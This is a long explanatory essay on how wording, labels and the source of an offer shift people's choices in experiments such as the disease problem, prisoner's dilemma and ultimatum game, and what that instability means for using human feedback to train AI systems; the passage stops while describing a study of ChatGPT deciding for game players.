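# How Framing and Cue Effects Make Stated Preferences Unstable, and What This Means for Asking People What They Want from AI

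## What a stated preference is and what would make it unstable

A stated preference is what a person says or marks as better when asked. Economists, pollsters and AI companies collect many stated preferences, and mostly treat them as a guide to what people would choose however the question was worded. For decades, psychologists and economists have tested this assumption by changing the wording of a choice while keeping its consequences the same, and people's answers often change. Researchers still disagree about how much the answers change and why, which matters in practice because companies now use people's answers to shape how AI systems behave.

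Two people each play the same game for money, in which they make one choice, another player makes one, and a printed table determines what everybody earns. Their instructions are identical, except that one set calls the other player "your partner" and the other set says "opponent". *Friend-or-foe intentionality priming in an extensive form trust game* (Burnham, McCabe and Smith, 2000) reports an experiment on this contrast. If the person with a partner shares and the person with an opponent does not, the gap might just reflect a difference of character, so experimenters compare large groups and assign the wording at random. If the gap remains, it is hard to explain, because the wording does not change the payoffs. Someone who cares only about money has no reason to respond to it, and someone who cares about the other player's earnings would seem to have the same reason to share in both cases.

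### Payoffs, frames and cues

Economists usually define preferences over payoffs, the money or points each person receives from a combination of choices. Camerer and Fehr, in *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games*, use "social preferences" to mean how people rank different allocations of material payoffs to themselves and others. Under that definition, a change of wording that doesn't affect any payoff shouldn't change the preference either, so the partner and opponent case looks odd to an economist, though perhaps less odd to other people.

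A frame is the way a choice is described, which can change while the material outcomes stay the same. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) used "decision frame" in a slightly different sense, to mean the decision-maker's own conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies. That conception depends partly on the wording and partly on the person's norms, habits and character, so two people who read the same text may understand the choice differently.

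A cue is a detail around a choice, such as a label or the identity of the person making an offer, that leaves the payoffs unchanged. Burks, Carpenter and Verhoogen (2003) warn that small differences in how experimenters describe or run a game may cue people to follow very different norms. Experimenters try to avoid this by using bland wording. Bartoš and Levely (2023) explain in *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies* that instructions refer to "deducting points" instead of "punishment", and to contributions to "account A" instead of "cooperation". But bland wording is also a way of describing the choice, and one that few people encounter outside a laboratory.

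Invariance is the requirement that a preference between two options stay the same when the options are described in different but equivalent ways. The requirement has obvious appeal, but philosophers and psychologists disagree about when two descriptions are equivalent.

A person can give two different answers without having an unstable preference. She may choose one option in March and the other in June because she has learned something or changed her mind, in which case the June answer is her current preference. Or she may misread the question, click the wrong box, or care so little that her answer is close to random. These errors have no consistent direction, so averaging many answers tends to cancel them out. Inconsistent answers can also be informative. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept in *Position* that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that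 can be quantified.

Instability across frames differs in that the answer shifts in a predictable direction with the wording, though the person has learned nothing new about the outcomes. Asking more people in the same words gives a more precise estimate of the shifted answer but doesn't remove the shift. Asking the same people twice also does little to help, since someone who is swayed by the frame may be swayed both times and appear consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore separate the checks. Repeating an item in a later session tests stability over time, varying the wording of equivalent items tests for framing, and randomising the order of presentation tests for order effects.

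### The games

Much of the evidence on labels comes from a few games that economists designed to measure how people treat one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3 each | 0 for the first, 4 for the second |
| **First player defects** | 4 for the first, 0 for the second | 1 each |

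The first player earns one more point by defecting whatever the second player does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the second cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the second defects. The same is true for the second player. If both follow that reasoning, each gets 1 point when they could have had 3.

The same payoffs can also be read as a choice about whether to give up one point so that the other player gains three, whatever that player does. Someone who values another person's point at more than a third of her own will cooperate regardless of what she expects. But many people seem to be conditional cooperators, who cooperate as long as others do, so their choice depends on a guess about the other player. The payoff table doesn't help them make that guess, but a word such as "partner" might.

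Bartoš and Levely set out the rules of the other standard games:

- In the trust game, an investor may send part of an endowment to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies the amount (usually by three), and the trustee decides how much to send back. Selfish players would send nothing and return nothing, but investors on average send about half of what they have, and trustees return around 37% of what reaches them.
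- In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of an endowment, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Responders often refuse low offers, at a cost to themselves.
- In the dictator game, one player divides an endowment and the other has no say. Most dictators give something away.
- In the public goods game, each member of a group puts any part of an endowment into a common account, and the experimenter multiplies the total by a factor greater than one but smaller than the number of players and divides it equally among everyone. Each player earns most by contributing nothing, while the group earns most when everyone contributes everything.

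With two players, the public goods game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each player starts with 4 points and contributes all or nothing to a common account, which is multiplied by 1.5. If both contribute, each finishes with 6, and if neither does, each keeps 4. If only one contributes, the contributor finishes with 3 and the free rider with 7. Each of these payoffs is 3 more than the corresponding figure in the table.

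### The disease problem

In the classic demonstration of framing, Tversky and Kahneman gave classroom questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. They asked 152 of the students to imagine an outbreak that would kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. Under the first, 200 people would be saved. The second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the first programme.

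Another 155 students read the same story with different wording. Under the first programme, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Of these students, 22% chose the sure option. The outcomes were the same in both versions, because saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, and the two gambles are also equivalent.

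Each student saw only one version, so we cannot tell which students would have switched. But if the two groups were alike, 72% of the students would choose the sure programme under the first wording and only 22% under the second, so at least half would change their choice when the wording changed.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people evaluate risky options. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. A prospect that yields outcome *x* with probability *p* and outcome *y* with probability *q* has the overall value

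*w*(*p*)*v*(*x*) + *w*(*q*)*v*(*y*)

where *v* is the subjective value of an outcome and *w* the weight a person gives to a probability. The curve *v* flattens as gains grow and also as losses grow, and it is steeper for losses. Talk of lives saved sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so that every outcome is a gain, and the first 200 lives count for more than a third of what 600 would. The sure option wins. Talk of deaths sets the reference point at nobody dying. Four hundred deaths then feel worse than two-thirds of 600 deaths, and the gamble wins.

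A square-root curve, chosen only for easy arithmetic, shows the size of the effect when probabilities are taken at face value. Saving 200 people for certain is worth about 14.1, compared with 8.2 for a one-third chance of saving 600. Losing 400 people for certain counts as a loss of 20, compared with 16.3 for a two-thirds chance of losing 600.

Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians as among students, and they found related effects in choices about money. In one problem, 150 people faced two decisions together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000; the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73% of people. Combined, those choices amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The other two options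 combine to give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in either case. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the pairs already combined, all 86 respondents chose the better one. In a version with smaller amounts, where one participant in ten would play for real money, 60% still picked the worse combination.

That problem has a right answer, which people recognise once they see the options side by side, but the disease problem seems to have none. Tversky and Kahneman compared frames to vantage points in a mountain range. If two peaks seem to change relative height as a walker moves, she knows that some of her impressions are wrong, even if she cannot tell which, because the peaks have actual heights. Choices have no such independent standard. People generally want their preferences not to depend on the frame, but when shown an inconsistency they often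 cannot say which answer to give up. Tversky and Kahneman also thought that the usual demand for consistent preferences was of little help here, since it requires people to remove the conflict but offers no guidance on how.

### How answers reach an AI system

Human answers guide AI systems in several ways. The most developed is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ghafouri and colleagues describe in three stages. First, human annotators compare two replies from a language model and mark the better one, or rate a single reply. Next, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements so that it can score replies no human has seen. Finally, they train the language model to produce replies that score well.

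The procedure assumes that the annotator has a preference between the replies and that the task captures it. Ghafouri and colleagues think this is reasonable when one reply is clearly better, but much less safe for judgements about harm, political neutrality or controversial advice. A reward model learns from annotators' choices, so if the wording of the task biases those choices in one direction, the reward model learns to predict the bias, and the language model is then trained towards it.

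Companies also ask the public about principles. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI compared the views of members of the public with rankings from a reasoning model prompted to apply the Spec, and the two mostly agreed. But OpenAI acknowledged that a line in the Spec about fulfilling requests from any point on the opinion spectrum could be interpreted in many ways, which could lead to different rankings. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the company revised the Spec in October 2026, it again asked the public where they disagreed with its balance.

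The instructions that users type are another kind of stated preference. Under OpenAI's revised Model Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) also calls for models that understand human intentions and values, so that they can use judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. Conversations and memories count as evidence of what a user prefers.

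OpenAI's Model Spec, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), criticizes both a model that follows instructions only literally or aims at immediate approval and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. It may raise these points, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

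This is sensible advice for someone about to send an angry email, the example in the Spec. The disease problem is harder because a person who has read both descriptions has all the relevant information and may still not know which programme she prefers. The model would also have to describe the options to her, and its wording could determine which one she chooses.

By 2011, people thinking about the goals of future AI systems had taken up the disease problem because it raises the question of what an AI should take a person to want when the person's choice depends on the frame. A system that learned from the first group of students would favour the sure programme, and one that learned from the second group would favour the gamble, though the epidemic and the programmes are the same. An AI could count only the preferences that survive rewording, but on the 1981 figures it would then have no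 preference to act on for at least half of the students.

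## Experiments in which a label changes how people play the same game

The disease problem changes the description of the outcomes from lives saved to deaths. Label experiments keep the words and figures for the payoffs the same and change only the name of the game, the other player or the moves. A label effect is any resulting difference in choices, and in several experiments it has been negligible.

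Most of this work uses the prisoner's dilemma and its group version, the public goods game.

### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

*The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) reports the experiment that many later studies start from. According to study notes on the paper, Coconote's *Pre-Read Week 6* (2025), 48 male Stanford undergraduates played seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. The experimenters called it the Wall Street Game for some of them and the Community Game for others.

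Players cooperated 34.6 percentage points more often in the Community Game, according to a table of earlier experiments in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold and colleagues, 2023). The table also lists a 1993 report by Samuels and Ross, in which the Community name more than doubled cooperation. That report has the same design and shares two of the first study's three authors, so it may be an earlier account of the same data rather than a replication.

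Before the game, advisers from the students' dormitories predicted who would cooperate and who would defect. Their predictions did not distinguish the cooperators from the defectors. Liberman and colleagues contrasted this with the large effect of the game's name, and that contrast made the study well known among psychologists who think people put too much weight on character and too little on how a situation looks to the person in it.

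I would be less sure about reputation than about the name, were this a bet, because 48 players is very few.

Suppose each student had made a single choice, half of them had played under each name, and about half had cooperated. An experiment of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting a 40-percentage-point gap in cooperation, and less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a 20-point gap. Students whose advisers think them cooperative might well cooperate 15 points more often than other students, and this experiment would probably not have detected it.

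Seven rounds give a steadier measure of each player than one round would, but the two members of a pair also react to each other. If one defects in the first round and the other retaliates, a small initial difference can grow into a large one by the seventh. The first round therefore best isolates the effect of the name, and in that round too the effect was far larger than the people making predictions had expected.

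In the second experiment, trainee pilots in the Israeli Air Force played five rounds of the same game, called either the Bursa Game, after the Hebrew word for a stock exchange, or the Kommuna Game. Their flight instructors made the predictions. The trainees cooperated more under the communal name, and the instructors' predictions were no more useful than the dormitory advisers' had been, even though instructors assess trainees for a living.

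In a third study, people predicted their own and others' moves under the different names and underestimated how much the name would matter. Pointing out the contrast between the names improved their predictions, but according to Coconote they still underestimated the effect. This may be the paper's most useful result for people who write questions, since they may misjudge the effect of the words they choose.

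### Names for the other player and for the moves

Burnham and colleagues called the other player either "partner" or "opponent" and left the game unnamed. These words replaced "counterpart", the usual term in instructions for a trust game. The game measures the investor's trust and the trustee's repayment separately. The trustee already knows what the investor has done, so if a word changes how much the trustee returns, a guess about the investor's move cannot be the reason.

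Zhong, Loewenstein and Murnighan (2007) called the prisoner's dilemma either the "cutthroat game" or the "trust game" and compared both with a neutral version. According to *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021), people cooperated more with the labels than without them, although most said they had paid the labels no attention. In a second experiment, labels also led people to expect more cooperation from others. Zhong and colleagues concluded that researchers and participants "may not have been thinking or speaking the same language" about these games.

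Labels can also reduce cooperation. In one early study, people cooperated less when the two moves were called "cooperation" and "competition" than when they were called by letters. The experimenters thought the words made the payoffs easier to follow, which helped people see that defecting earned more. Mieth and colleagues regard negative results like this as exceptions.

Their own experiments used moral labels for the moves and let participants punish the other player. Each participant played 20 rounds and saw a new face on the screen each time. If both players cooperated, each earned 10 cents, and if both defected, neither earned anything. If only one defected, the defector earned 20 cents and the cooperator lost 10. Half of the participants chose between buttons marked "I cooperate" and "I cheat", and the other half between "A" and "B". After each round, the participant could spend up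 to 9 cents to take ten times that amount from the other player. Participants learned only at the end that the other players were a computer program that cooperated half the time.

In the first experiment, with 98 people, the labels had no detectable effect on cooperation, but they did affect punishment. Participants punished defectors more often under the moral labels, whether they had cooperated or defected themselves. Mieth and colleagues call it hypocritical punishment when a defector punishes another defector. Defectors were no more likely to punish cooperators under the moral labels, so the labels had not simply made people more vindictive.

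In the second experiment, with 93 people, the program could also punish, and this time the moral labels raised cooperation too. The effect was small by the usual statistical conventions. Mieth and colleagues suggest that a norm of cooperation influences people more when others enforce it.

The label may instead have changed people's behaviour by helping them learn the payoffs, rather than by appealing to their morals. The program took between 10 and 90 cents from anyone who defected against a cooperator. If every amount was equally likely, a participant who always defected lost about 15 cents a round, while one who always cooperated broke even. Cooperation was therefore the selfish choice, whereas in the first experiment defection had earned 10 cents a round more. People may have found it easier to connect the fine with their own behaviour when the button was labelled "I cheat" than when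 it was labelled "B".

### The replication record

Bernold and colleagues list eleven label experiments, all with real money. Four of the two-player experiments compared a communal name with a commercial one. Liberman's is the smallest of the four and has the largest gap in cooperation. Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) found a gap about half as large as Liberman's, and Columbus and colleagues (2020) found one about a third as large as Liberman's. De Haan and Van Veldhuizen (2015), who used "Banker" as the commercial name, found slightly less cooperation under the communal name. Engel and Rand (2014) compared a labelled game with an unlabelled one and found no significant difference.

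By contrast, five group experiments found no clear overall effect of the label. Brandts and Schwieren (2009) compared two names, as did *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods game* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2014). Rege and Telle (2004), Dufwenberg and colleagues (2011) and Tsikas (2018) each compared a label with plain instructions.

The table leaves out the 1993 report, which has no sample size or gap. For two-player games, the gap is the difference in the percentage of cooperative choices. For groups, it is the difference in contributions as a percentage of what each player started with.

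| Experiment | Group size | People | Comparison | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberman and colleagues | 2 | 48 | Community / Wall Street | +34.6 |
| Ellingsen and colleagues | 2 | 448 | Community / Wall Street | +18.5 |
| Columbus and colleagues | 2 | 204 | Community / Stock Exchange | +10.7 |
| De Haan and Van Veldhuizen | 2 | 52 | Community / Banker | −8.9 |
| Engel and Rand | 2 | 204 | Contribution / no label | not reported |
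| Brandts and Schwieren | 4 | 93 | Community / Stock Exchange | −0.5 |
| Eriksson and Strimling | 4 | 168 | Teamwork / Paying Taxes | +8.7 |
| Rege and Telle | 10 | 40 | Community / no label | +20.7 |
| Dufwenberg and colleagues | 3 | 117 | Community / no label | not reported |
| Tsikas | 4 | 95 | Tax Avoidance / no label | −2.0 |

Bernold and colleagues report a sample of 528 people for Eriksson and Strimling's study, but that total includes everyone who played without a label. Only 168 people took part in the comparison of the two names.

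Sample size explains a good deal of the disagreement. With 48 people making one choice each, the margin of error on the gap is about 28 points. Only a larger gap would be statistically significant, and a gap that large requires either a very large true effect or one inflated by chance. The margin is about 9 points for Ellingsen and colleagues and 14 for Columbus and colleagues. If the first result of 35 points was partly luck, we would expect larger samples to show smaller gaps, and they did, at 19 and 11 points. De Haan and Van Veldhuizen's negative result has a margin of 27 points, so it is compatible with a true gap of 15 points in the usual direction.

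Some of the reversals may be real. Dufwenberg and colleagues ran the same experiment in Switzerland and Germany, telling some participants that they were in a "community experiment". As Eriksson and Strimling recount, contributions rose in Switzerland and fell in Germany. Dufwenberg and colleagues pointed out that *Gemeinschaft*, the German word for community, has good associations in Switzerland and bad ones in Germany, for historical reasons. This explanation is plausible, but one can find a plausible explanation for almost any surprising result. If it is right, the label changed contributions in both countries, and averaging the two would make it look as if the label had no effect.

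Bernold and colleagues also conclude that label effects are generally weaker in groups than in pairs. Part of that difference comes from the units. When people can only cooperate or defect, and split about evenly, the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual choices vary, is 50 points. When people choose how much to contribute, they can also pick values in between, and the standard deviation in Eriksson and Strimling's experiment was about 30 points. The 8.7-point gap in that experiment is therefore 0.29 standard deviations. That looks like an ordinary label effect, since it falls between Columbus and colleagues' 0.21 and Ellingsen and colleagues' 0.37 or so. Brandts and Schwieren's gap is close to zero in either unit.

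### What people make of a game without a label

Eriksson and Strimling suspected that people given a game without a label supply one themselves, so an unlabelled game may not be a neutral baseline for measuring a label's effect. They described a public goods game in abstract terms to a mathematics class at a Swedish university and asked the students what it reminded them of. Common answers included teamwork, investments, gambling and paying taxes.

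They then described the game to American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. This version had four players with 100 units each, and the experimenters would double whatever the group contributed. In the first study, 193 people read a description that didn't name the game and said what they would contribute. Afterwards, 61% agreed that the game clearly resembled teamwork. Those who agreed had offered 55.9 units on average, and the rest had offered 44.7.

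Another 90 people read the same description with a name attached. They offered 56.9 units when it was called "The Teamwork Game" and 40.7 when it was called "The Paying Taxes Game". People who saw the word "teamwork" behaved much like people who had thought of teamwork themselves.

The third study gave every participant a one in ten chance of playing for real money. The difference between the two names shrank to the 8.7 points in the table, just short of statistical significance. More than three-quarters of the 358 people who saw no name associated the game with teamwork, and they again contributed more than the rest.

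Generous people may be quicker to see teamwork, in which case the association would be a sign of their generosity and not a cause of it. Eriksson and Strimling reply that Yamagishi and colleagues (2013), in a Japanese study of several two-player games, found a similar link that did not depend on how much weight people generally gave to others' payoffs. Eriksson and Strimling also tried to change the associations by telling people that participants commonly put in all of their money, or none of it. The share who saw teamwork was 63% with "none" and 79% with "all", and contributions for real money rose from 48.3 units to 62.4.

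But by their own estimate, the change in associations accounted for only 3.6 of those 14.1 units. Most of the rest presumably came from the plain information about what other people do. Even the 3.6 comes from comparing people who associated the game with teamwork with people who did not, and those people may differ in other ways, so it is uncertain how much associations affect contributions. It seems safe to make the weaker claim that people who read the same bland instructions do not all interpret the game the same way.

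In the third study, people who saw no name and decided before anyone asked them about teamwork contributed 54.7 units on average, compared with 58.6 for the Teamwork name and 49.9 for Paying Taxes. The unlabelled game therefore fell about halfway between the two. This makes sense if three-quarters of players think of teamwork anyway, because the Teamwork name can then influence only the remaining quarter. An experimenter would need about 2,000 people to detect a gap of 4 units reliably when contributions vary this much. The four experiments in the table that compared a label with none had between 40 and 204 people, so their failure to find a significant effect is weak evidence that labels do nothing.

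*Testing isomorphic invariance across social dilemma games* (Buso, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment on two descriptions that many experimenters would consider neutral. The 384 participants, all students at Luiss University in Italy, saw identical payoff tables. Half chose option "o", option "a" or a mixture of the two, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The others received tokens and chose how many to invest in a joint project, as in a public goods game. Average cooperation, on a scale from 0 (complete free riding) to 1 (full cooperation), was 0.50 with the abstract options and 0.35 with the joint project.

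This experiment tests a whole description rather than a name, so it does not replicate the Wall Street experiment, but it does show how hard it can be to guess the direction of an effect. Buso and colleagues had reasons to expect either result. Talk of a joint project might encourage people to think as a group, but people who start with tokens may feel that they own them. The second influence seems to have been stronger.

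The experiment also offers some evidence that a third player does not reliably make the wording matter less. In the first round, the gap was 17 points in pairs and only 5 in groups of three, which was not statistically significant. But among people who played both rounds in groups of three, the gap in the second round was 26 points.

Whether the other player has a move to anticipate may matter more. In *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz described the same choices as either giving or taking. The wording affected people's choices and beliefs in prisoner's dilemmas, but not in dictator games, where the other person has no move.

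### How large an effect to expect

Weighted by number of participants, the four two-player comparisons between names show an average gap of about 15 points in favour of the communal name. Leaving out the Stanford study, the most famous of the four, lowers the average only to 14. Ellingsen and colleagues supplied 60% of the participants, however, so the average depends heavily on their results. It may also be too high, because experiments that find no effect are less likely to be published. For two strongly contrasting names in a two-player game, the gap is probably 10 to 15 points, or 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. That is far smaller than the 50-point swing in the disease problem, but it still means that at least one person in ten would choose differently under the other name.

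A reasonable guess is that a single label shifts play by about 5 points compared with plain instructions. The direction depends on what the word means to the people reading it and what they would have thought of without it.

The effect may be larger when nothing is at stake, as in most surveys. Eriksson and Strimling found a gap of 16 points between the two names for their game when people only said what they would contribute, and 9 points when they might have to pay. Only 90 people took part in the hypothetical comparison, so the difference between the two gaps is uncertain.

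## Experiments in which the source of an offer changes the response

A source effect occurs when people respond differently to an identical offer or text because of who or what they think it comes from. The source may be another player, a hostile government or, for text labelled as AI-written, a machine. Experimenters can often change the source by changing a line of the instructions, as they do with labels. But people can learn more from a source than from a label, such as who keeps the rest of the money, whether anyone meant to treat them badly, or whether a proposal has drawbacks they can't see. A large source effect may therefore reflect a sensible response to a real difference.

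### Low offers from people and computers

*When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (Blount, 1995) compared offers from another person with offers from a random device in the ultimatum game. In this game, a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Responders accepted small offers more readily when they came from the device, so they seemed to object to unfair treatment and not only to unequal amounts.

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, credit Blount with keeping the chances of high and low offers the same in both conditions. Otherwise, participants might have been reacting to how generous the device was compared with a person. But they point out that participants in the human condition had to decide both what they would offer and what they would accept before they learned their role, while those in the random condition only decided what to accept. That difference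 could have affected their answers. In one condition, the experimenters made the offers while participants believed that other people had made them, and some may have guessed this.

Sanfey and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, scanned the brains of 19 people as they played the responder. Each participant first met ten supposed partners, then played one round with each of them and ten with a computer. Each round involved splitting $10. The researchers had fixed the offers in advance, so every participant received the same ten from both sources: five of $5, one of $3, two of $2 and two of $1.

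Participants accepted every even split. The table shows how often they accepted the lowest offers. The figures for computer offers are calculated from the test statistics in the paper.

| Offer out of $10 | Accepted from a person | Accepted from a computer |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 53% | 84% |
| $1 | 39% | 66% |

These are large gaps, but each percentage comes from only 38 decisions by 19 people. The statistical tests treated the decisions as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The scans showed more activity in the anterior insula, a region associated with pain and disgust, for low offers from a person than for low offers from a computer. Sanfey and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of a stronger emotional reaction.

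Later experiments mostly show the same pattern, though less clearly. In *Money talks*, 28 people refused 34% of the proposals from humans and 18% of those from computers, counting fair and unfair proposals together. The 44 people in *I'm Worth More than That* also tended to refuse unequal offers more often when they came from humans, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. For the 51 people in *Gut feelings and the reaction to perceived inequity*, the odds of refusal were about twice as high for a human offer as for a computer offer. *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* reports almost no overall difference, with people accepting 53% of computer offers and 52% of human ones. That game included a passive third player who also received a share, so it is not a close replication.

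A more basic problem with most of these comparisons is that a computer has no use for money. A responder who refuses $2 from a person takes $8 away from that person, but refusing $2 from a computer costs nobody else anything. Someone who dislikes being worse off than another person therefore has a reason to refuse the person's offer and accept the computer's. The source changes the payoffs to people even when the amounts on the screen are the same, so it is more than a cue in the sense used here.

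*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* compares the ordinary ultimatum game with an impunity game, in which a responder who refuses loses her own share but the proposer keeps his. Proposers did not know which game they were playing, so they had no reason to make different offers. Responders refused 33.3% of unfair offers in the ordinary game and only 6.5% in the impunity game. Other experimenters have found refusal rates of around 45% even when refusing could not make the outcome fairer, so anger alone may be enough to make some people refuse. Still, a good part of the leniency towards computers could arise because refusing their offers achieves nothing.

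### When dice decide for a person

Falk and colleagues avoided this problem by having a person keep the money whether or not they had made the choice. They paired 112 students in Zurich, and each student started with 12 points. The first player in each pair could take up to 6 points from the second, or give up to 6, which the experimenters tripled. The second player could then reward the first by handing over points, or spend points to punish the first, who lost three points for each one spent.

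For 33 of the second players, the first player chose what to do. For the other 23, an experimenter came to their desk and rolled two ten-sided dice to set the first player's move. The odds of each move matched how often people had chosen it in an earlier experiment. Second players in both conditions saw those frequencies, so they had the same grounds for expecting good or bad treatment.

When the first player chose to take 6 points, second players reduced that player's earnings by 8.1 points on average, compared with 1.4 points when a dice roll determined the same move. They rewarded a gift of 6 points with 6.6 points when the first player chose to give it, and with 1.4 points when the dice roll determined it. No second player behaved purely selfishly when the first player chose the move, but 30% did when it was determined by dice.

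A source effect may not be a sign of unstable preferences, because a person's offer carries an intention and a machine's does not. This experiment strongly supports that objection. The outcomes, the people receiving the money and the likely moves were all the same, so the only remaining difference was whether somebody had chosen the move. A second player who punishes a move when a person chose it, but not when dice determined it, can have a stable view about how people should treat her. Whether she faced the same options in both cases depends on whether the other player's intention counts as part of an option.

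Intentions can also differ when the source stays the same. Falk and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which proposers could keep 8 points and offer 2, or choose one alternative. Responders refused the 8–2 split 44% of the time when the alternative was an even split, but only 9% of the time when the alternative was to keep all 10. Offering 2 points was unkind when the proposer could have offered 5, but almost generous when the only other choice was to offer nothing.

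*There's Something about a Fair Split* reports a similar pattern among 50 people. They refused 8–2 offers 47.3% of the time when the proposer could have split the money evenly, and 18.6% of the time when the alternative was more unfair. In some rounds, a computer chose instead of the proposer, which lowered refusals only from 33.2% to 30.5% on average, a much weaker effect than the dice had in Zurich. Perhaps people forgive a dice roll they have watched more readily than a computer's choice they can't see. The Zurich players could also lose half their starting points, which may have provoked them more than a small offer would.

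### Proposals from the other side

Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger used the term "reactive devaluation" for people valuing a proposal less because an adversary made it. Stillinger and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in nuclear weapons by both the United States and the Soviet Union. When people were told the plan came from President Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States. That fell to 80% when they were told it came from unnamed policy analysts, and to 44% when they were told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

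Most of the 46-point gap in approval between the two leaders comes from distrust of Gorbachev. Compared with attributing the proposal to the analysts, attributing it to Reagan raised approval by 10 points, while attributing it to Gorbachev lowered it by 36.

A pedestrian might have good reason to be suspicious, because few people can judge how an arms treaty would affect the balance of power, and the Soviet leader presumably knew more and wanted a different result. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that when a proposal's value is uncertain, an opponent's support is evidence about that value. Ross (1995) had already recognised this in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*.

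Such evidence can be strong. Suppose half of all plans would be good for your country and half bad, and your adversary is twice as likely to propose a bad one as a good one. Before you read the adversary's plan, it has a one-in-three chance of being good. A careful person would therefore rate the same text lower when it came from the adversary. She would be wrong only if she discounted it by more than the evidence justified, and the pedestrian study cannot measure how large a discount was justified.

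Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) used real peace plans in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*. In their first study, Israeli Jews rated an Israeli government plan less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In the second, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they were told it came from the other side.

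People in that study also responded to political differences within a side. Jewish hawks thought a proposal from Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not. Arab participants were also wary of it. The hawks and doves were from the same national group as the government, so national loyalty alone cannot explain why they disagreed. Their disagreement makes more sense if people consider whether a proposal's author shares their aims.

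A third study by Maoz and colleagues looked at how people interpret the terms of a peace plan. Such a plan leaves many details for readers to fill in, and they may imagine different arrangements depending on who wrote it. If so, two people can read the same sentence and rate two different plans. Players seem to do something similar with unlabeled games.

The source can also make a message more persuasive. *The impact of third-party communications on the Israeli-Palestinian negotiations* (1999) compared an appeal from an American with the same appeal from a Palestinian. The American's appeal had a more positive effect on Israeli Jews, and how much more depended on whether they were hawks or doves. This fits the idea that people discount a speaker whose interests conflict with their own, though hostility toward the speaker could also explain it.

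Geoffrey Cohen (2003) found a similar effect with political parties in the United States. He showed liberal and conservative students either a generous or a strict welfare policy, and told some of them which party supported it. Students who weren't told judged the policy largely in line with their politics. Those who were told followed their party almost regardless of the policy's content, and some liberals supported a strict policy while conservatives supported a generous one. They denied that their party had influenced them, but expected it to influence other people.

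Party support is also evidence for a voter who has no time to study welfare policy. But Cohen's students had read a description of the policy, so they had less to guess. In his fourth study, the party's position changed what students assumed about the facts of the policy and what they thought it stood for morally. The result is therefore harder to interpret as a change in values, since the students may have been picturing different policies.

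Later work suggests that the effect is not always this strong. In two experiments, John Bullock (2011) gave people a fair amount of information about a policy, and it affected their views at least as much as the positions of their party's politicians did. Readers probably rely on the source most when the text gives them little other information.

### When ChatGPT decides for a partner

Economic games can remove the uncertainty about hidden costs, because everyone knows what each outcome pays. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent test of this kind, in which a person received the money even when a machine made the choice. The researchers preregistered the experiment by publishing their hypotheses and main tests in advance. Of the 3,552 participants, 2,905 played games and 647 tried to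 tell human choices from those of ChatGPT.

In each pair, one player was supported by ChatGPT, which could decide for them. The researchers had collected ChatGPT's choices beforehand from a version released in January 2023. In one treatment, ChatGPT took over at random half the time. In another, the supported player chose whether to delegate. In both, the other player gave two answers, one for a human decision and one for a decision by ChatGPT. In the third, the supported player could delegate in secret, so the other player gave a single answer without knowing who would decide. The researchers ran each treatment with and without a short questionnaire that adapted ChatGPT's choices to the supported player's personality.

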